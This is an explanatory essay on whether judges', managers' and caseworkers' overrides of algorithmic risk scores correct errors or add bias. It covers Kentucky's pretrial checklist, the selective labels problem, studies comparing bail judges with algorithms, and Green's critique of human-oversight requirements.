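# Do Human Overrides of Algorithmic Risk Scores Correct Errors or Add Bias?

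## How risk scores, recommendations and overrides work

Courts, probation services, welfare agencies and lenders use algorithms to estimate the risk of outcomes such as a missed court date, a new arrest, harm to a child or an unpaid loan. The algorithm uses recorded facts about a person to compute a risk score, which is a number or category. In most of these settings, a judge, caseworker or loan officer sees the score, often with a recommended action, and may decide differently. A decision that departs from the score or recommendation is called an override.

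The argument for allowing overrides is that every risk score produces some errors, and a person in the room can see things that a formula with a dozen inputs misses. But officials make mistakes too, which is part of why agencies adopted algorithms. It is hard to tell whether an override corrects an error or adds one, mainly because nobody finds out what would have happened to the people the official turned down.

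### A checklist from Kentucky

Some risk scores come from machine-learning models with hundreds of inputs, and others come from short checklists. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist that Kentucky used for arrested people between March 2011 and mid-2013. The state's pretrial services agency used Kentucky court data to fit a regression, a statistical model of how strongly each recorded fact was associated with misconduct. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. The checklist had twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points.

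| Question | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified means of support? | 0 | 1 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for a missed court date, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case? | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier missed court date for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
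| Prior misdemeanor convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent crime convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

Police arrest Daniel, an invented defendant, for a minor theft while an earlier case against him is still open. The open case adds 7 points to his risk score. The pretrial officer cannot verify a local address, which adds 2. Daniel once missed a hearing in a misdemeanor case, which adds 2, and an old misdemeanor conviction adds another 2. He works full time, the theft is not a serious felony, and no other question adds points, so his total is 13.

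Kentucky classed totals of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Daniel's total of 13 is therefore moderate, one point below high, and without his job he would be high risk. The judge, who decided by telephone, heard only the level, so he could not tell whether Daniel had scored 6 or 13. "Moderate" meant that a defendant ranked between the low and high groups, with no stated probability of misconduct.

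Errors can enter a risk score at several points. The officer could record a "yes" on the address question only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, confirmed it, so a long-term resident whose phone was dead might get the same 2 points as someone passing through. The weights are also estimates. In March 2011, a revision raised the weight of a pending case from 5 points to 7 and lowered that of a missed court date from 4 to 2. Still, *Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument Validation* (Austin, Ocker and Bhati, 2010) found a strong association between the three risk levels of the version then in use and missed hearings or new arrests. That association describes groups, and a group with a higher rate of misconduct can still include many people who would attend every hearing.

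### From prediction to recommendation

Daniel's score of 13 is a prediction that ranks him against other defendants, but it doesn't determine what the court should do with him. A recommendation attaches an action to a range of scores. A new Kentucky law did this in June 2011 without changing the checklist. It recommended release without money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for the high-risk group.

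Albright points out that the data did not dictate the cutoff of 14. About 90% of cases scored below it, but judges had previously released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. If the legislature had only wanted to match judges' existing practice, it would have recommended release for scores below 4. Both cutoffs are compatible with the same ranking of defendants. The choice between them depends on how much misconduct a state will tolerate to keep people out of jail, which a regression cannot determine.

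The Public Safety Assessment, a tool now common in American courts, separates scoring from recommending. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to calculate three scores, for missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A separate formula then combines the scores with factors such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehavior to produce a recommendation. Two counties could therefore give the same defendant identical scores but different recommendations.

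An override requires a recommendation and the freedom to reject it, so an official who receives only a score has, strictly speaking, nothing to override. Kentucky judges had wide freedom to reject recommendations. The state's statute, in FindLaw's current text, requires the court to consider the assessment but lets the court determine how much risk the defendant poses. In the period Albright studied, a judge could reject the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Kentucky has since let a rule alone decide some cases. According to Darcy (2026), in *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview*, pretrial staff now release low- and moderate-risk defendants on certain nonviolent misdemeanor charges without calling a judge.

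An override is harsher when the official does something more severe than the recommendation, such as setting bail for Daniel, and more lenient when the official does something milder. Policy design affects which kind occurs. Kentucky's law recommended only leniency, so every override of it was harsher. In Dane County, the formula could recommend cash bail or release on a signature, so the judge could override it in either direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues count 162 more lenient overrides and 70 harsher ones among the 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. The judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail and about one in nine of those for release.

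Most of those overrides seem to have been decisions the judge would have reached anyway. The researchers randomly withheld the recommendation from the judge in a further 943 cases, and the judge's decision differed from it in 30% of them, compared with 24% of the cases where the judge could see it.

### Two reasons to depart from a score

The number of overrides does not show whether an official predicts well or badly, because overrides with different motives can look identical. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) distinguishes two such motives. A judge may accept the score's ranking of defendants but want to release more or fewer of them, or she may think the ranking itself is wrong.

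An example with ten invented defendants illustrates the difference. Suppose a policy recommends release for scores up to 13 and detention for higher scores, and a judge decides as follows.

| Defendant | Score | Recommendation | Judge's decision | Misconduct before trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | release | release | no |
| B | 3 | release | release | no |
| C | 5 | release | release | yes |
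| D | 7 | release | release | no |
| E | 9 | release | detain | unknown |
| F | 11 | release | detain | unknown |
| G | 13 | release | release | yes |
| H | 15 | detain | release | no |
| I | 17 | detain | release | yes |
| J | 20 | detain | detain | unknown |

A stricter colleague might release only A, B, C and D, overriding three recommendations, all in the harsher direction. She has still followed the ranking exactly, and an algorithm told to release four people would have picked the same four. Her overrides reflect her view of how many people should await trial in jail and give no evidence about her skill at prediction.

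The judge in the table instead releases seven people, as many as the policy recommends, but he detains E and F, whom the policy would release, and releases H and I, whom it would detain. He assumes that his own judgment of who is risky is more accurate than the score.

To isolate that bet, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Let $M_j$ be the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who go on to commit misconduct, and $M_{s(j)}$ the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number, starting from the lowest scores. The measure is

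$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

A positive value means the judge's discretion makes decisions less accurate, and a negative value means it makes them more accurate. The value is zero by construction for the strict colleague.

Rankings can differ because the judge weighs the recorded facts differently, for example by giving parole status more weight than the checklist does. They can also differ because the judge has private information, which in this literature means anything the official can see and the algorithm cannot. This includes a pretrial officer's warning about a threat to a victim, but also the defendant's looks or the judge's mood after a local football game, so only some of it predicts misconduct.

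The comparison also assumes that judges are trying only to minimize misconduct. That is fair for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues study, where the law permits no other aim, but it would be a poor assumption for sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals at once.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Whether the judge in the table does better than the score depends on how E and F, two defendants he jailed, would have behaved if released. Three of the seven defendants he released commit misconduct, a rate of 43%. The policy would have released A to G. C and G commit misconduct and A, B and D do not, but the records contain no such outcome for E and F because they could not miss a hearing or be arrested on the street while in jail. If both would have behaved, the policy's rate is two in seven and the judge has made things worse. If neither would have, the rate is four in seven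 and he has made things better. If only one would have, the two rates are equal.

This is the selective labels problem, named in *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). The official's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. A researcher who uses only the people who were both recommended for release and released (A, B, C, D and G) finds misconduct in two of five, or 40%, and concludes that the policy slightly outperforms the judge. If E and F were in fact dangerous, the judge outperformed the policy, but by identifying and detaining them, the judge removed from the data the cases that would have counted against the algorithm.

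More lenient overrides can be checked against what happened next (defendant H came back to court, and defendant I got into trouble), but harsher ones cannot. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a microlending company. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved applicants the algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records when officers refused applicants it would have approved, because no loan was made.

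Officials face this asymmetry too. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges, could not pay bail of $7,500, and spent 83 days in jail before trial. We cannot know whether he would have come to court if he had been released. McKay argues that decision-makers have a reason to lean toward harshness when their only visible mistakes are the lenient ones.

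Researchers have partly filled the gap, mostly by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the people whom lenient judges released, use the algorithm to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compare the results with that judge's. Angelova and colleagues use courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Defendants like E and F sometimes come before a judge who releases them, and their outcomes can be used to estimate how similar defendants in jail would have behaved if released.

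Ben-Michael and colleagues instead randomize whether the judge sees the recommendation. The two sets of cases are then alike on average, so the same unknown number of people in each would have behaved well if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one set, he detains correspondingly fewer, so the unknown number cancels when one set's results are subtracted from the other's. Apart from sampling error, this gives the exact effect of showing the recommendation. The performance of the score acting alone can only be estimated as a range, which widens with the share of people whom the judge detained but the score would have released. In the table that share is two in ten.

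### Accuracy, disparity and bias

A decision about E is accurate if the judge releases him when he would behave if released, or detains him when he would not. Accuracy across many cases is the share of decisions that are correct. This measure counts a mistaken release and a mistaken detention equally, which not everyone would accept. D'Amour notes that in lending, the two kinds of error hurt different people, since a bad loan hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant.

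A disparity is any difference in how groups fare, whatever its cause. Bias is a narrower term for treating people from different groups differently when they are alike in the respects that should decide the case.

An override can make decisions more accurate while creating a disparity in release rates. Suppose a court hears ten defendants from each of two neighborhoods, North and South, and the policy would release seven from each. In each neighborhood, five of those seven would behave, and two of the three it would detain would not. The policy is then right about 14 of the 20 defendants, or 70%, and the release rates are equal. Now suppose the judge detains two of the South defendants the policy would release. Both had told an officer that they planned to leave the state, and both would have fled. Accuracy rises to 80%, but South's release rate falls to 50% while North's stays at 70%.

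Whether the judge was biased depends on what the North defendants said. If none of them had said anything similar, he treated like cases alike, even though the result was a disparity. If two had announced the same plan and he released them, his overrides were biased but still made the court more accurate than the policy alone.

An override can also reduce disparity while lowering accuracy. Suppose a policy releases eight people from North and six from South, and a judge releases two more from South, both of whom then miss their hearings. The override eliminates the disparity but lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. The same override can therefore look good or bad depending on whether a study reports only disparity or only accuracy.

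### Why a person keeps the last word

Governments mostly insist that a person be able to override the algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasize the official's discretion, including a Canadian directive that requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. The usual reasons are that a person can catch the algorithm's mistakes, respond to circumstances the formula leaves out, and give the subject of the decision the dignity of an individual judgment.

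The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it upheld a sentencing decision in which the judge had considered a commercial risk score called COMPAS. The court wrote that the score was "not determinative" because other independent factors supported the decision (opinion on FindLaw).

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" their output. Those people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily. Both requirements are in the European Commission's *Article 14* text. The Act's list of high-risk systems, in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes those that assess eligibility for public benefits and those that score creditworthiness. The obligations for these systems were postponed and now start in December 2027, according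 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Green objects that these policies give officials the power to override on the unproven assumption that they will use it well. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong.

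## Three views of human discretion over a score

Psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s about whether experts can tell when a formula is wrong. People who study risk scores now take roughly three positions. Some would restrict overrides because they think officials who depart from a score usually make the decision worse. Others want officials to remain free to override a score because it leaves out facts that can decide a case. Green and other critics of the algorithms argue that letting officials override a flawed score does not make it safe to use.

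### Limit overrides

People who would restrict overrides reason as follows:

1. A formula fitted to past cases predicts at least as well as experts do, and often better.
2. Experts sometimes know things that the formula leaves out, but they are bad at judging which of those things should change the prediction.
3. Experts who can reject the formula's prediction therefore reject it too often, and they spoil more correct predictions than they fix wrong ones.
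4. Some decisions, such as bail, depend mainly on a prediction, so better predictions make them better.

They conclude that officials should follow the score in all but a few cases.

The claim that formulas predict at least as well as experts goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with a statistical rule at predicting outcomes such as success in training or new offenses by people on parole. The rule did at least as well in nearly all of them. A larger review by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of comparison, and the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties,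 so the evidence that formulas do at least as well as experts is stronger than the evidence that they do better.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, offered an explanation in 1979. People are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them, whereas a formula combines them the same way every time. Dawes found that the exact weights hardly mattered. Even a rule that put the predictors on a common scale and added them up often predicted better than experts did. Kentucky's checklist, which uses whole-number points, is similar to such a rule.

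Evidence is mixed on whether people predict reoffending as accurately as algorithms. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that laypeople were as accurate as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. That is closer to a bail judge's situation, since a judge who jails someone never finds out whether it was necessary.

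Most of these studies compare an expert with a formula, but an expert who overrides a formula has seen its result. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, describes an experiment that tested this situation. Clinicians used tests of intellectual ability to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians identified 58% on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's result, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

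Bail decisions allowed a much larger comparison. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City arrest records and estimated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who was released. To help account for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulations, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. But every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these reductions were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

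Those figures assume that the court follows the model every time. The judges in the data had never seen the model, so the comparison supports the claim that formulas predict well but doesn't show how judges would use one. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges using only recorded facts, and it made better decisions than the judges did. Whatever else the judges were reacting to in the courtroom, including any private information, seems to have misled them on balance.

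That need not be true of every judge. Ashesh Rambachan, whose later study of New York City appears in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be higher, but the estimate is no basis for assuming that all judges predict badly.

Hiring managers offer a closer parallel to overrides, because they do see a score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but did not require it. Turnover was a constant problem, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The companies adopted the test at different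 times in different places, which let the researchers estimate its effect. New hires stayed about 25% longer, which shows that the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then measured how often each manager went against the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the applicant pool allowed. Suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as three exceptions. The maximum is 14, because the manager could have hired two reds, each ahead of seven better-rated applicants. The exception rate is therefore 3/14, or 21%. The average in the data was 22%.

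In data on 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with tenures about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. The test also improved tenure much less at locations where managers made many exceptions.

A manager might make many exceptions because her green applicants happened to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over in one month and hired later. Greens who had first been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow did, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Managers could also have been accepting shorter tenure to get faster workers, but the researchers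 found no sign of this in the six companies that recorded output per hour.

This is good evidence that many of the exceptions were mistakes, though the companies did not assign discretion at random. The researchers also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants turned down offers. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The researchers warn that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where managers supervise the people they hire and can learn from their mistakes.

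Critics reject the premise about private information. They think officials can recognize at least some cases in which the score is badly wrong, and that a strict limit on overrides would leave those errors uncorrected.

### Keep discretion

The argument for leaving officials free to depart from a score also has four premises:

1. A formula uses only the facts that its designers chose and that someone recorded, and the records contain mistakes.
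2. Some cases turn on a fact outside the formula.
3. The law asks judges to weigh more than the probability of a bad outcome.
4. An official who hears the case can recognize when one of these things matters and give it the right weight.

Meehl supplied the best-known example. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula's prediction. The formula omits broken legs only because they are so rare that none appeared in the data. Writers on prediction now call this a broken-leg case. It shows that a person with no special skill at weighing evidence can sometimes beat a formula that is better on average.

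But Meehl did not think experts should depart from formulas freely, because he worried that clinicians who were allowed to make exceptions for broken legs would start to find such exceptions in too many cases. A clinician's feeling that a patient is unusually motivated is harder to verify than a leg in a cast, and the effect of that motivation is more open to dispute than the effect of a broken leg on going out.

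A judge who corrects a formula's errors in exceptional cases can still do worse than the formula if she also overrides it in ordinary ones. Suppose a formula makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of 100 defendants. It is wrong about five broken-leg cases and right about 76 of the other 95, or 80%. A judge who reverses only the five broken-leg predictions raises the number of correct predictions from 76 to 81. Now suppose she also reverses 20 ordinary predictions because the defendants strike her as unusual, and these impressions have no predictive value. On average, 16 of those predictions were right and four were wrong, so she loses 12 correct predictions and ends up with 69, fewer than if she had followed the formula throughout. In general, if both kinds of error count equally, reversing a prediction helps only when that prediction is more likely to be wrong than right.

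Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is an exception to the formula. We should listen to them only if they are right more often than the formula is in the same cases. This test is hard to apply to bail, because we can see how an exception turned out only when the judge was more lenient than the score recommended.

How often officials depart from a score also matters, because "broken legs", the decisive facts a score leaves out, are rare by definition. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from staff recommendations for release as much as 66% of the time. Rare facts cannot explain a rate that high. The judges may have wanted to release fewer people, which is a disagreement about policy rather than a claim to have noticed something about a particular defendant.

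Judges' own accounts give a better idea of what they think they notice. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Hearings commonly lasted about five minutes.

Many of the judges thought that scores gave too much weight to old criminal records. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old defendant charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine. His score was high because of a long criminal history, and the pretrial office recommended the strictest conditions if she released him, but she rejected the recommendation. Another judge, Williams, worried that points for unemployment or an unfinished education would penalize some populations more than others without showing that anyone was dangerous. She also distrusted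 the data because some of it came from defendants and a full criminal history was not always available in time.

Judges also override scores to be harsher. Garcia complained that the score left out juvenile records, victims and weapons, and she was especially concerned about guns with extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual. Months after the interview, Esthappan watched her handle six cases from a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score and a charge involving an extended magazine. She interrupted the public defender to order detention and said the charge outweighed the score.

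Of these examples, the missing criminal history comes closest to a broken-leg case, because a judge who knows that the record is incomplete knows that the score rests on a false input. The case of the 62-year-old is less clear. All four courts' tools already included age, so a judge who discounts the score because the defendant is old may be counting age twice. But a simple checklist might give too much weight to a conviction from 30 years ago, and then the judge would be right to discount the score. The gun is outside the formula, but guns are common in big-city court cases. Researchers could test whether the presence of a gun predicts new violence, and add it to the score if it does.

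The legal premise also matters in the gun case. Judges told Esthappan that the law requires them to impose the least restrictive conditions they can and to protect the public. A risk score can inform the decision, but a judge still has to decide how much danger justifies jail. She may reasonably treat a small chance of a shooting as worse than a large chance of a missed hearing. If the score combines the two risks, she has a reason to depart from it even when its prediction is perfect.

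Sentencing leaves more room for such reasons. Virginia gives judges a risk assessment meant to steer low-risk drug and property offenders away from prison. Garrett and Monahan found that in 2016, 58% of offenders the tool classed as low risk did not get an alternative sentence. Some of this reflected distrust of the tool. One judge who ignored the worksheets said, "I also don't go to psychics." But most judges surveyed agreed that the risk of reoffending should count at sentencing, and most said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge with no treatment program to send people to may accept the score and still impose a prison term.

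The judges' accounts of when they follow a score are less reassuring. Williams found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, which is reasonable. Judge Miller advised colleagues to follow the score when they were already going to release someone on a promise to return, because it would be "more accurate than your gut". Others deferred for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Judge Brown usually looked for the reasons behind a high score, but went straight to the number when he was in a hurry. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up.

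Judges also feared news stories about people they had released who then hurt someone, and in one county they spoke of a rule named after the local newspaper. They faced no similar embarrassment for jailing someone harmless. Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores when doing so helps them justify a decision, often a punitive one, and otherwise ignore them.

Critics of broad discretion do not accept that officials can tell when to depart from a score, and Esthappan's interviews give them some support. If a judge checks the reasoning behind a score only when the calendar is light, only defendants heard on quiet days benefit from her judgment. But the interviews record what judges say they do, and Esthappan did not measure whether their departures led to more or fewer missed hearings and arrests.

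### Human review does not make a flawed score safe

Both of those arguments are about how much weight to give the official. Green is more concerned with what happens when a government treats the official as a reason to trust the algorithm:

1. Governments use algorithms that make serious errors, treat some groups unfairly or suit the decision badly, and they point to human oversight as the protection.
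2. People cannot reliably provide that protection.
3. A requirement for human oversight therefore leaves the harm in place while making the algorithm look acceptable.
4. Agencies should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

The 41 official texts in Green's survey include 23 proposed or enacted laws and eight pieces of policy guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of tool: risk assessments in criminal justice, and a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse. Texts that take the same approach to oversight use similar wording. Together, the texts call for officials to notice wrong predictions, correct for bias, or decide how much weight to give an algorithm in a particular case.

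Green first objects that people do these things badly. Some rely too much on the algorithm and let its errors through, while others override it when it was right. Because these failures are opposites, an agency cannot fix both by telling officials to trust the algorithm more or to trust it less. Working conditions add to the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green, commenting on Google's bans of Gmail accounts, as saying that the human reviewers have many cases and a tight schedule. Judges with five-minute hearings face similar pressure.

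He also objects that if officials cannot catch the errors, requiring them to review every decision gives the public a false sense of security. The requirement also lets the agency and the company that sold the algorithm blame a bad decision on the caseworker who approved it, even though she did not choose the algorithm and may have had no practical way to see what was wrong with it.

In *Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, for example, the court required written warnings about the limitations of COMPAS. These warnings protect defendants only if judges can work out how far to discount a particular score. A judge cannot determine the size of the error for an individual defendant from a warning that the tool may overstate the risk of some groups.

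Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the task, with evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without democratic approval. If an algorithm violated fundamental rights or was too unreliable, human review would not make it acceptable. But Green rejects a general ban on government algorithms, and he doesn't want governments to respond to weak oversight by letting algorithms decide alone.

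The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of human review that failed. The Dutch tax authority, which paid parents a childcare allowance, used an algorithm to select applications for officials to check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) recount in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* that the algorithm used nationality as a predictor and that the officials' decisions then discriminated against minorities. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found discrimination at both stages. The automated selection treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and officials used nationality when they investigated organized fraud. The tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families for repayments, many of them ruinous, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

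A reviewer can correct an algorithm's bias only if she does not share it. In the Dutch case, the algorithm sent a disproportionate number of foreign parents' files to an office that already treated foreign nationality as suspicious. This fits Green's argument, but it also fits the argument for limiting officials' discretion, since the investigators did not need an algorithm to discriminate. We cannot infer from one notorious failure how often human review succeeds, because errors that officials correct rarely make the news.

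Supporters of risk scores can accept all of Green's criticisms of human oversight and still reject the burden of proof he places on agencies. If an agency rejects an algorithm, an official still makes the decision, without having to prove that she predicts well. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right about New York, a long approval process could keep people in jail whom a model would have released without increasing crime. Green would answer that agencies should present this kind of evidence. But a simulation in which judges always follow the model's recommendations would meet only part of the requirement, because the agency would also need to show what happens when judges can overrule them.

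### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over limits on overrides is about how often the score is wrong in the cases that officials choose to override. The score's overall accuracy does not settle this, because officials may pick out the minority of cases in which it fails. Angelova and colleagues test this directly by comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate. It also matters whether the officials who do well have learned something the score leaves out or are only weighing the same recorded facts differently. An agency could build a better weighting into the score, but it would still need a person to notice a rare but decisive fact that the score omits.

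To address worries about the Dutch case, we need to know not only about accuracy but also whether officials depart from the same score in the same way for people of different groups, and whether their departures reduce or increase the disparities that the score produces.

It is also unclear how far poor oversight can be improved. The judges Esthappan studied relied on scores when they were short of time, and the hiring managers rarely worked with the people they had chosen. If officials override scores well when they have time, better information and regular feedback on the results of their decisions, then Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general, and agencies could improve those conditions instead of restricting the power to override. Laboratory experiments, including those Green ran with Yiling Chen, can vary some of these conditions directly.

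The hardest claim to check is that human oversight helps bad algorithms gain acceptance. Green's survey establishes what the policies require, but to find out whether they do this harm, researchers would need to know which algorithms governments would have rejected without an official to make the final decision.

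## Whether judges who override predict better than the score

Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues study see a risk score and depart from its recommendation in nearly one case in five. Most of these judges would have seen less misconduct by defendants if they had followed the score's ranking, while a small minority seem to have improved on it. In a randomized trial in Wisconsin, the judge did better than the score, but much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things.

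### Bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city

The data come from a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where the pretrial agency has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. They cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, and a recommendation based on both. The algorithm recommends detention only for defendants who score 6 for new arrests, which it did in about 16% of cases. It recommends release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

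The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's race, gender and address and a detailed description of the charges. A pretrial officer can add warnings and, with a supervisor's approval, recommend an override. In one sample report, the algorithm recommended releasing a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer recommended something harsher, noting a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. Officers recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly all of them harsher.

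Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, and the defendant appears on video from the jail. The prosecutor is almost never present, and the public defender adds little. The researchers obtained the reports, so they could see most of what the judges knew.

Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. The court runs around the clock and judges rotate through its shifts, so which judge a defendant got depended mostly on when the case came in and was close to random. Among cases from comparable shifts, lenient judges did not get noticeably safer defendants than strict ones.

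### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

The researchers compare the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge releases with the algorithm's rate if it released the same share. Suppose a judge named Rivera hears 100 defendants and releases 80. Fourteen of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again, so her misconduct rate is 17.5%. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores.

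| | 80 lowest scores | 20 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera releases | 68 people, 8 with misconduct | 12 people, 6 with misconduct |
| Rivera jails | 12 people, 2 would have misbehaved | 8 people, 2 would have misbehaved |

Of the 80 people the algorithm would release, ten would misbehave, a rate of 12.5%. Rivera's discretion therefore raises the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points, to 17.5%. The whole increase arises because she jailed 12 people with low scores, two of whom would have misbehaved, and in their place released 12 people with high scores, six of whom did.

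The table also allows a comparison with random release. Eighteen of the 100 defendants would misbehave if released, so a court that released 80 at random would have a misconduct rate of about 18%. Rivera's rate is only slightly lower.

### Estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved

In a real court, nobody knows the bottom row of that table. A cautious researcher could check whether the conclusion holds both if every jailed defendant would have misbehaved and if none would have. Angelova and colleagues tried this and learned almost nothing, because the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 0% in the first case and 98% in the second.

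Comparing judges narrows the range. Because assignment is close to random, each judge gets about the same mix of the city's defendants whose scores are low enough for Rivera's left-hand column. If a judge releases all of them, we can observe the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the kind of people Rivera jails. If no judge does, the researchers draw a line through the judges' results and extend it. For example, if the misconduct rate is 10.5% for judges who release 80% of the group and 11.5% for judges who release 90%, the line reaches 12.5% at full release.

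The researchers estimated defendants' misconduct rate under the algorithm at nine cutoffs. Their estimates include 11.5% if the algorithm released the 69% of defendants with the lowest scores, 13.0% if it released 80%, and 14.7% if it released everyone. A judge who releases 80% of defendants has to keep misconduct below 13.0% to beat the algorithm.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the same release rates, defendants' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues calculate that following the algorithm's ranking would prevent about 300 offenses a year without jailing more people. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the version the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The more detailed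 results here are from the 2023 working paper.

The 90% includes a correction for luck. In the raw data, 76% of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the algorithm. Some of the rest were probably lucky in which defendants they were assigned, and the correction estimates how many. The standard error is 6 points, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth.

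Some judges consistently get better results than others. When the researchers used the earlier half of each judge's cases to predict results in the later half, a judge predicted to do one point worse relative to the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse on average. This doesn't by itself prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

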